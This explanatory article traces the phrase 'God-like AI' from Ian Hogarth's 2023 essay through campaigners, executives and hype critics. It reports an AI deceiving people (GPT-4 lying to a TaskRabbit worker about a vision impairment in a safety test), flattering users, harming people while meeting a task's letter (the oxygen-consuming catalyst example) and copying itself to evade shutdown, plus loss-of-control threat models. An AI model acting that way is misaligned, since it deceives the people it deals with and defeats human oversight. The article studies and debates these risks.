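# "God-like AI": the phrase from Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay onward, its users and its critics

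## Hogarth's essay and what it calls God-like AI

"God-like AI" means artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, able to learn on its own and reshape the world. The British technology investor Ian Hogarth brought the phrase to a wide readership in his April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He meant it as a warning, because he thought a handful of companies were racing to build such a system without knowing how to make it safe, and he wanted governments to step in. Other people have since described AI as a god, some in fear and some in hope. Critics object that such language is hype serving the companies, or that it mystifies a technology people need to understand.

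Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do any intellectual task a human can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. International Business Times' *Trump Creates The 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the US administration recently started writing "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" in federal communications. Under that usage, the term might cover even an ordinary chatbot. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

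Hogarth wrote as an insider. He studied engineering at Cambridge, where in 2005 he built a system that learned to label breast-cancer biopsy images, and later co-founded a music start-up. From 2014 he invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, a developer of large AI models, in which he held a small stake. He also wrote the annual State of AI report with another investor, Nathan Benaich.

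### The argument

Hogarth begins with a dinner party at an AI researcher's London flat in February 2023. He asked a guest who had made important contributions to the field how far away AGI was, and the guest replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth adds that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He asked whether the guest shouldn't be warning people, and could see that the guest felt the responsibility but seemed pulled along by the pace of progress. Back home, Hogarth thought of his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth "without democratic oversight".

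Hogarth writes that a three-letter acronym does not convey the enormity of AGI, so he calls it "God-like AI". He acknowledges that nobody has built it and that it is very hard to predict when it will arrive. But he writes that it could be beyond human control or understanding, and could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

His case that it might come soon rests mostly on computing power. By his figures, the computation used to train the largest models rose from 10¹⁶ operations in 2012 to 10²⁴ in 2022, a factor of one hundred million. (He gives the unit as operations per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the total computation used in training.) Training data grew from 150 gigabytes of labelled images to 45,000 gigabytes, which he describes as the entire internet. Over the same decade, models went from recognising pictures at a beginner's level to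 passing the bar exam.

Hogarth mentions limits, quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning against mistaking "performance for competence", but he is more struck by signs of deception. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers prompted the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive people, but because the researchers had set the task, it is weak evidence that the model would tend to do so unprompted.

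Hogarth's account of the race focuses mainly on two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to create a system vastly more intelligent than any human, and Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit competitor to DeepMind, but it became a for-profit company in 2019. People at both companies had spoken openly of catastrophe. In 2011, Legg ranked AI as the "number one risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and in early 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

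Hogarth draws on conversations with industry leaders and their public statements to infer three motives for building God-like AI. The leaders sincerely believe that success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that everyone will be better off if their own organisation is in control, and they want a place in history. The second motive best explains why there is a race, because every company can believe this about itself at the same time. Investment speeds up the race. In 2012 DeepMind was the only AGI start-up and received $23 million, whereas by 2023 at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20 billion. American and European researchers also told Hogarth they feared that China would build God-like AI first. He doubted it, partly because he thought the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping.

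Some of the harms Hogarth fears had already begun, such as the distress of people attached to chatbots and the use of cloned voices and faces. He illustrates the harm that could reach everyone with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not hurt fish. The system devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The system could cause this harm without being hostile, because the instructions did not rule it out.

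Alignment research exists to prevent such outcomes, and Hogarth called it "essentially an unsolved research problem". Engineers can explain how ordinary software turns inputs into outputs because they wrote it, but of large AI systems he said, "We don't really program them — we grow them." Their abilities can jump as they grow, so the behaviour of one model is a poor guide to the next. He considered most alignment work up to then cosmetic, since it taught models to withhold bad answers and determined testers kept finding ways round it.

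Hogarth cited two-year-old figures from his own 2021 State of AI report, which counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI labs. They made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic had 42 per cent of its team on alignment in 2021, but he thought it was caught in the same race.

Hogarth models his remedies on the regulation of biology. Governments control gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, far more tightly than they control drug development. He would regulate "God-like AGI" like the virus research and narrowly useful AI like a new drug. He imagines an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts could work on God-like AI while the law barred everyone else from doing so. No system could leave the Island for sale until it was provably safe. By his own account, nobody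 knew how to show that such a system was safe, so in practice this would have been an indefinite ban on selling one.

He points to CERN, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory, as a precedent and says he would support a practical plan to turn the AI companies into a similar organisation. He also suggests steps that people could take at once. Governments could hold hearings and question AI leaders under oath about their timelines, the security problems found in testing and their confidence in achieving alignment, with independent experts to cross-examine them. Employees could put the same questions to their managers. The leading labs could coordinate more closely or merge, and OpenAI's charter already expressed a willingness to "merge and assist". Hogarth himself would stop investing in companies that contributed to the race.

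### What makes the AI God-like

Hogarth first gives a usual definition of AGI, as a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He then describes God-like AI as "a superintelligent computer" that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He presents this as a more accurate name for AGI. But a machine that only matched people at every task would meet the usual definition of AGI without being superintelligent. The other properties do little to distinguish God-like AI from AGI, because humans have them too. The distinction therefore depends on the word "superintelligent", which he does not define.

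Later in the essay, Hogarth writes that much of the argument over regulation comes down to how soon AGI will arrive and whether it will be God-like or "merely 'human level'". On this wording, AGI could exist without being God-like. In the final paragraph, he predicts that someone will eventually work out how to cut humans out of the process that improves AI, and that the resulting God-like AI will be "capable of infinite self-improvement".

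A reader can connect these passages into an argument. More data and compute make models more capable, and companies keep buying both. If that goes on, some model will be able to do any task a human can. That includes AI research, so the model could take over designing its successors. Each successor would be better at designing the next, until the latest was far beyond human ability and its makers could neither understand nor control it.

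Hogarth supports the link between compute and capability with his figures, and the loss of control with his account of alignment. The idea that AGI could do AI research follows from his definition, if "any task" is taken literally. His argument is weakest in the step from a machine that can do AI research to one that leaves humanity far behind. He hints at support for this step by noting that DeepMind's game-playing programs surpassed human level, and his table of capabilities lists recent models as improving themselves by "reasoning" out loud. But games have exact conditions for winning, which most research lacks, and a model that answers better after reasoning has not redesigned itself. Hogarth doesn't ask whether the gains would compound or would shrink as each improvement became harder to find and had to wait for new chips or slow experiments, and he gives no argument for "infinite".

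Hogarth's essay offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that AI could jump from human level to something far greater. It doesn't mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued at length that a machine might make that jump in a very short time, or the premises of his argument. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, a sceptic, sets out those premises one at a time in his 2016 Idle Words talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, starting with the premise that thinking minds exist.

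The gap also affects Hogarth's proposed remedies. His scheme has strict rules for God-like AGI and lighter ones for narrow AI, but a general system at about human level fits neither category. Enforcing the Island would raise the same difficulty, because a prosecutor would have to show that a company was attempting to build God-like AI and not just a better model.

### Earlier talk of godlike machines

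The comparison predates Hogarth. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis had long written of "godlike" machines, which he called artilects, and in *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted a war between people who wanted to build them and people determined to stop them. The comparison could also be a compliment. Hogarth quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who said in 2017 that DeepMind's program had become "like a god of Go". Fear of runaway machine intelligence was common in the technology industry well before 2023. In the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski said that Bostrom's argument had persuaded Stephen Hawking, Musk and many Silicon Valley investors. He opened with a story that Hogarth would tell seven years later, about the physicists who checked in advance whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Both men point out that the physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to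 work out the answer, and that nobody can yet do the same for machine intelligence.

Hogarth gave the idea a short name and brought it to a general audience. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, picked out the essay that April as "insightful — but also terrifying", and in September TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) called it "viral".

### Hogarth in government

Two months after the essay appeared, the British government asked Hogarth to lead its new AI safety body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) gives 12 June 2023 as the start of his post. The body, which Hogarth chaired under all four of its names, began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. SC Magazine UK's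 *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* reported that the new name was meant to reflect "its focus on serious AI risks with security implications".

Hogarth's last term as chair in the department's register ran to 9 December 2025, but he was still chair in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In August, Kahn's *A troubling rogue AI incident* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and that Henry de Zoete had become its director. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment but did not mention a new chair.

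The post cost Hogarth a great deal of money. He agreed to give up investments that overlapped with the taskforce's work, and sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he sold them at their June 2023 value so that he would not gain from later events. Anthropic was then worth a few billion dollars, but by May 2026 The Star was reporting that its value could soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. He remained a partner at Plural, the venture capital fund he had co-founded, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

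In office he spoke mostly of near-term risks. He told TIME that the taskforce would put research on these first, and gave the example of coding tools that could also help people mount cyberattacks. Another priority was the risk of AI making dangerous pathogens easier to design. He does not use the phrase "God-like AI" in his quoted remarks in TIME or in the New York Times report, where he said only that he believed in "getting the technology right" and that government had a role to play.

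### The forecasts

Hogarth expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest models of April 2023. This was faster growth than his own numbers implied, since a hundred-million-fold rise in ten years is about sixfold a year, or fortyfold in two. On the published figures, 100 was too high, but the outcome is hard to judge because most leading companies stopped publishing the compute behind their largest models. Meta was an exception, and reported that training its biggest 2024 model, Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 38 times the essay's figure for 2022. GPT-4 was already out when Hogarth wrote, but OpenAI had not disclosed its compute. If GPT-4 used more than 10²⁴ operations, the multiple would be smaller than 38.

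Hogarth was right that the race would continue and bring new abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, the institute Hogarth chairs found around the same time that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

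Hogarth's predictions about governments have a mixed record. He thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make them act, but Britain acted without one. It appointed him within two months of the essay, with a budget of £100 million, and hosted world leaders at a summit on AI safety in November 2023. He had also written that governments had a window "through 2023" to take control by regulating access to the most advanced hardware, and they did not use it that way. The body he went on to lead tests models and gives advice but has no regulatory power. According to Kahn, companies were still sharing their models with it by voluntary agreement as of August 2026.

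Who should be in charge remained unsettled through the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described two leading companies calling for external checks while developing their own private oversight systems. In October, Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, covered new British pledges and asked whether they went far enough. By December, Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, was urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and warning that it would need the support of the United States and China.

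Governments therefore missed Hogarth's window, though they may still have time to act. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the interviewer Tom Reed that the careful answer to when governments should slow the race was some time in the past, but the useful answer was now. He thought agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of the labs and the leaders of a couple of countries, could be enough to slow it. He added that none of the lab heads wanted to hear that argument.

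## Who took up the phrase, and what they use it for

Comparing AI to a god is more common than using Hogarth's exact words. Campaigners have warned of "godlike AI" much as he did. Technology executives have spoken of a "digital god" or a "God AI", some to describe what they or their rivals want to build and others to deny that anyone can build it. Few of these speakers show any sign of having read Hogarth's essay. People were comparing machines to gods long before 2023, so a similar phrase is weak evidence of his influence.

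### Warnings

Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, comes closest to Hogarth in wording and purpose. In autumn 2024 Leahy, Alfour and colleagues published *The Compendium*, a long online document about the risk of extinction, in which they called the thing they feared "godlike AI". When they announced it, they said that most of the arguments were old but that nobody had put them together as one worldview.

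Hogarth held shares in Conjecture when he wrote his essay, so he had probably heard Leahy's views. It is unclear whether Leahy used the phrase before April 2023. Either man could have picked it up from the other, or both from people around them.

The argument starts, as Hogarth's did, with companies growing their models without understanding what happens inside them. A 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the document, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, includes a segment called "AI is grown, not written". Companies are still racing to build AI smarter than people, backed by large technology firms and, increasingly, by governments. Like Hogarth, Leahy expects AI to take over the design of its successors, and he thinks those successors could outclass humanity very quickly.

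Leahy and colleagues next argue that powerful entities control weaker ones, using chess as an illustration. They put an average player's chances against a grandmaster at one in a million, and against the best chess program at practically zero. (By the standard rating formula, the average player would score about one point in every 1,800 games against the grandmaster, while one in a million is about right for the program.) Finally, they argue that systems this capable, acting on their own, will pursue goals that diverge from ours. In their view, the danger of godlike AI therefore lies in "its power and autonomy", even if the system is not hostile. Hogarth's example of the catalyst that eats the atmosphere's oxygen leads to the same conclusion.

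The argument about power leaves out two conditions. Greater strength leads to a loss of control only if the stronger side wants something different and nothing holds it back. Most armies could overthrow their civilian governments, but in many countries they never try, because officers accept the government's authority and a plotter would need many others to join in. The argument therefore depends on whether engineers can give an AI goals that people would endorse, and can check that they have succeeded. Leahy thinks that could take the best scientists 50 years. If he is roughly right, a system far more capable than humanity would be very dangerous whether or not anyone called it godlike.

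Leahy now wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, an interview for a German channel, he says he shut down Conjecture because it lacked the money for safety research. He then joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that informs governments about the risks. He argues that the ban has to come first because "if a superintelligence exists, it's already too late". Asked why people could not just pull the plug, he compares the task to switching off Google, which runs on many servers, earns a lot of money and has lawyers and guards to defend it. He adds that an AI could also copy itself around the world. He warns that the point of no return may be only 18 months away.

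This goes further than Hogarth's Island, where selected experts could have kept working on God-like AI in a secure facility. It also has a problem of definition. Leahy describes superintelligence as completely autonomous AI that is more competent at everything than all of humanity combined. By his own argument, a ban that applied only to such systems would take effect too late. The law would have to stop developers at an earlier point that regulators could measure.

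Robert Wright, an American journalist, also writes to warn about AI, but he is more hopeful and far more interested in religion. His earlier books include *Three Scientists and Their Gods* and *The Evolution of God*, so he could easily have thought of the comparison without Hogarth's essay. In *The God Test*, Wright (2026) first attributes the image to people he calls "sci-fi AI doomers", who imagine AI as "a kind of God" that does not wish humanity well. The title refers to a different comparison, between the future and the gods of the past, who demanded that people become better and threatened them with disaster if they failed. Humanity passes the test by becoming wise and cooperative enough to handle AI. Simon & Schuster, which published the book in June 2026, describes the reward as a world in which humanity thrives and finds deeper meaning.

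Reviewers also found a bolder claim in the book. According to Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026), a review on a personal blog, Wright expects humanity to create God soon, and his comparison with the God of Christianity is only partly a joke. The New Republic describes the test as whether people can cooperate well enough to create "a kindly god".

Wright supports this language with a theory of evolution. He sees AI as the climax of a process that began with the origin of life, and he thinks selection is still shaping the models. Companies compete for users, and users often prefer a flattering or tactful AI to an honest one, so the market favours deception. The New Republic's reviewer calls the idea that evolution moves towards complexity nonsense, since bacteria and worms are still here and many complex species have died out. This objection weakens Wright's account of AI as evolution's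 climax but doesn't affect his argument about users, which depends only on a competitive market.

Wright's remedy is a global community, and he thinks people could move toward it partly by meditating and better understanding their own motives. Even small steps might make international agreements on AI more likely. Bayesian Investor is sympathetic but finds the advice "underwhelming" compared with the talk of cosmic importance, and wants some detail on which AI policies to adopt.

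### Descriptions and promises

In April 2023 Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson about his old conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page. Futurism quotes Musk as saying that Page wanted "digital superintelligence, basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible". A photo caption in the Associated Press article *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) dates the interview to 13 April, apparently the day Hogarth's essay appeared, and Fox broadcast it the following Monday. Musk and Hogarth almost certainly arrived at their phrases independently.

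"Digital god" was Musk's summary of Page's view, and Musk was not neutral. At the DealBook Summit in New York that November, according to the transcript in Rev's *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview*, he said that Page had called him a speciesist, or someone prejudiced in favour of his own species, and had ended their friendship after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. Musk portrayed Page as reckless and said he had set up OpenAI as a counterweight. By the time he spoke to Carlson, Musk had also formed an AI company, X.AI, which the Associated Press traced to a Nevada filing of 9 March.

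At the summit Musk used the phrase for his own predictions. The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked what writers should think about AI companies training on their work. Musk replied that "by the time these lawsuits are decided, we'll have digital God", and that he would ask it then. US judges gave their first rulings in such cases in 2025, so he was wrong about some of the suits. Earlier he had laughed that a model is only a file full of numbers, "and that's our digital god".

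When Sorkin pressed him for a date, Musk dropped the religious language. He said that in less than three years AI would be smarter than the smartest human at anything, and gave writing a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's or discovering new physics as examples. He added that such a system might still not be smarter than all humans working with their computers. The phrase was a joke, but he took the subject seriously, telling Sorkin that he had lost sleep over the danger and considered AI more dangerous than nuclear bombs.

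Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used another phrase with a religious ring, "magic intelligence in the sky", in a Financial Times interview in November 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* reports that he was explaining what his company sells. He said its single product was intelligence, and that ChatGPT, the tools for developers and the new GPT store were channels into it rather than products in their own right. He was also hoping for more money from Microsoft, which had already invested $10 billion.

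Altman did not mention a god, and "the sky" may just be a play on cloud computing, since customers reach OpenAI's models over the internet. He was more sober in the rest of the interview. Fox Business' *ChatGPT company OpenAI aiming for 'superintelligence,' as it seeks more Microsoft funding* quotes him on research into "how to build superintelligence", and Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman* reports him saying that AGI was still a long way off. His phrase is a sales description with a sense of wonder, and it has no traceable link to Hogarth.

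### Rejections

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, brought up "God AI" to dismiss the idea in No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative*, a podcast episode released on 8 January 2026. PC Gamer quotes him as guessing that "someday we will have God AI", with "someday" measured on "biblical scales" or even galactic ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, he thinks it would have to understand human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". He said that no such AI existed and that he saw no researchers with a reasonable ability to create one.

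In May, Jensen Huang applied the image of God to people, complaining that chief executives who predict catastrophe "adopt a God complex, and before you know it you know everything". He asked them to keep to the facts (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

In September, Huang posted on X that AGI was here (Duprey 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). He was responding to GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

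These statements do not contradict one another outright. AGI only has to match people, while Huang's God AI would have to be supreme in many sciences at once, so AGI could exist without it. His remark in May was about the people making predictions, not what machines can do.

Huang's January and September statements are still in tension. Human experts already study genomes, design proteins and do physics, so a system that could do any intellectual task a human can would do all of that too. Little more than the word "supremely" would separate it from the God AI that he put on a biblical timescale in January. The statements are easier to reconcile if he means something weaker by AGI, as his earlier appeal to popular agents suggests, but then the arrival of AGI is less significant than his announcement implied.

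Huang named nobody in May, but Ma points out that one of the predictions Huang called "ridiculous", the loss of half of all entry-level jobs, resembles a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei has also objected to religious talk about AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he was often put off by public figures, including the heads of AI companies, who spoke of the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. He also disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise and laden with hype, and used "powerful AI" instead.

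In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei argued that some of the least sensible people warning about AI had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thought they treated the risks in a quasi-religious way and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. "God-like AI" is a natural example of the language he had in mind.

Huang doubts that anyone can build god-like AI, while Amodei expects something close to it and objects mainly to the tone. Amodei's 2024 essay imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Its title, which he took from a poem by Richard Brautigan, also has some religious overtones.

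Leahy told Everlast AI that when Amodei writes such an essay, people should just ask him whether he is building something that could wipe out all humans and, if so, tell him to stop. Leahy also said that many people at the AI companies want humans to be replaced or improved, and that the idea is "really like a religion to them". Opponents of the industry who do not share his fears make the same comparison. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) likens belief in AGI to a church whose followers treat a request for evidence as a lack of faith.

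### From "God-like AI" to "superintelligence"

Leahy has changed his vocabulary. In the Everlast AI interview he said that the large companies used to call their goal AGI and that "Nowadays people prefer to say superintelligence", and he used that word throughout his case for a ban. He uses it to mean something very close to what Hogarth meant by God-like AI, including the autonomy and the lack of supervision. The plainer word probably suits a campaign for legislation better, because a lawmaker who proposed a ban on "God-like AI" would have trouble being taken seriously.

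AI companies also adopted the word "superintelligence", for their own reasons. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. Meta renamed its AI operation Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and that November Microsoft announced a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder. By then, Fortune (2025) notes, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and had begun to look beyond it to superintelligence.

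The companies still use the term "AGI", but its role has changed. According to Monroe, Altman joined Huang in September 2026 in announcing that the age of AGI had begun. An executive who says that AGI has arrived needs another name for what comes next, and "superintelligence" was available. The term is older than Hogarth's phrase, since Bostrom had used it as his book's title.

The US administration has gone further than any other government by using "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. This works against Hogarth's purpose. "Superintelligence" is a more exact name than "AGI" for what he feared, but it is little use as a warning when it can refer to any AI.

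Those who still compare AI to a god are mainly writers and broadcasters. The Week titled its explainer on superintelligent AI *The god in the machine*. On the day Wright's book came out, the podcast host Nathan Labenz said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* that it was now "strikingly plausible" that humanity would create "a God-like superintelligence" out of its collective inheritance. He did not know whether it would be a good god or a bad one. His phrase combines Hogarth's "God-like" with "superintelligence", the word that the companies and campaigners now prefer.

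## The objection that talk of God-like AI is hype

Critics who say that divine language about AI is hype usually mean that it brings AI companies money, that it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, and that the people who use it don't believe it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. For example, someone who sincerely believes the language can still raise money with it.

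### The 2023 statement and Hogarth's reply

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hogarth signed it. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, attacked the letter in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded.

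Hogarth wrote that the statement by Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) dismissed existentially dangerous God-like AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. Most of this is his paraphrase. Their statement, written two weeks before his essay appeared, never mentions God-like AI. They say that profit drives the race to build bigger systems, but not that companies use hype to raise capital. In the English wording quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they object to "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds".

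They complained mainly that the letter was a distraction that ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

Gebru has made the claim about money elsewhere. According to the interview *when you talk about these systems as conscious*, she thinks the industry is desperate for people to believe its products are all-powerful because such talk keeps the money coming. Hogarth's summary is therefore closer to her general view than to the statement. She has also used the image of a god. Hogarth quotes her advice to build systems with a well-defined purpose and not to "attempt to build a God". He says many alignment researchers had been arguing much the same.

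Hogarth replied to the critics that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive and overlap in important ways", and that with billions of dollars going into AI it should be possible to tackle both. He doesn't explain the overlap, but Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work the letter cited, gives an example. She had argued that AI in wide use today could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI could make those risks worse without reaching human-level intelligence.

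The point about money is weaker. The billions belonged mostly to companies competing to build more capable models, and Hogarth wrote that money was driving the race. The critics worried about the attention of lawmakers and journalists, which is harder to get with money.

### O'Sullivan's case against the builders

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes all three claims in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. He argues that when the heads of AI companies warn that their technology could end the world, they cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who need a great deal of capital, little regulation and control over the important decisions. The warning then becomes a reason to give the companies all of these. Each company can add that if it slows down, a less careful rival or China will build superintelligence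 first. O'Sullivan also argues that repeated predictions make superintelligence seem inevitable, so people stop asking whether anyone should build it.

O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. The episode is good evidence of who held power at OpenAI, but little evidence that such talk has power. Microsoft's money and the threat of a walkout decided the outcome, and Altman's side could have won without mentioning extinction.

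The argument also applies better to executives than to Hogarth. He wanted governments to take control of God-like AI away from companies, and he gave up valuable shares to work for a government. O'Sullivan criticises Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce for concentrating on extreme, hypothetical risks, but Hogarth, who ran it, had told TIME that research on near-term risks would come first. Some of their remedies are similar. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. They differ more over who should decide. Hogarth's Island was a place for experts, while O'Sullivan wants workers, local communities and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over how AI develops.

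### Money

An investor can value a tool that speeds up office work by estimating its sales. Sales estimates mean little for a machine that might be humanity's last invention, because even a small chance of owning it could seem worth a fortune. Warnings of extinction can strengthen the pitch to investors, since only a very powerful machine could be that dangerous. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI and why investors accept enormous valuations for companies without a steady path to profit.

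Jensen Huang thinks doom talk discourages investment in AI rather than attracting it. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he dismissed "God AI" and complained that doom talk was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer. In September 2026 he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and questioned the motives of the AI leaders who warn of one. Huang has a financial motive himself, because Nvidia sells the chips that the investment pays for.

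The two sides are partly talking about different things. Investors might like the phrase "digital god", which advertises power with no mention of danger, but dislike "lights out for all of us", which is only about the danger.

Researchers could help settle the matter by giving professional investors the same business plan with and without talk of superintelligence or extinction, and comparing how much they would invest. Pitch documents and investors' internal memos would show what persuaded them in real deals. Share prices after a public warning are less useful, because companies often issue warnings along with new models. Neither O'Sullivan nor Huang offers evidence of these kinds, so the case on both sides rests mostly on events that happened at the same time.

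The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for a causal link and found no evidence of one. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both, by impressing investors and alarming everyone else. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.)

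Companies could also make a great deal of money without warning of doom. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined technology executives' public remarks in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024. He noted that Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had meanwhile told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. But Nvidia sells chips to companies that do talk about superintelligence, so it could have profited from their pitch without repeating it.

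As an investor, Hogarth found it hard to persuade other investors to fund alignment, and he wrote that venture capital rewarded the race for more capable systems. If talk of danger attracted money, a company promising to control the danger should have been easier to fund. His account covers only the investors he knew, but it suggests that they wanted to fund powerful systems, and that warnings helped raise money only by implying that a system was powerful.

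Huang's claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's history. Few companies have warned more about AI, yet its value rose sharply between 2023 and 2026. It might have risen faster without the warnings, but they did not deter enough investors to stop it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes how, in June 2026, both companies were warning of danger while releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

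Critics also say that talk of God-like AI wins the companies lenient regulation. At least one executive feared the opposite. By Lovely's account, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook could harm the world. A decade later, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. In June 2026, however, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for binding regulation, and by September both his company and OpenAI were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Those assurances suggest that the companies think fear could hurt their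 business.

### Attention to present harms

In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna answered in Scientific American that the real threat was what AI companies' products were already doing. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. On this view, hearings about hypothetical AI take up time that lawmakers could spend on people harmed by existing systems. The focus on hypothetical AI also suits the companies, because they cannot be sued over systems they have not built.

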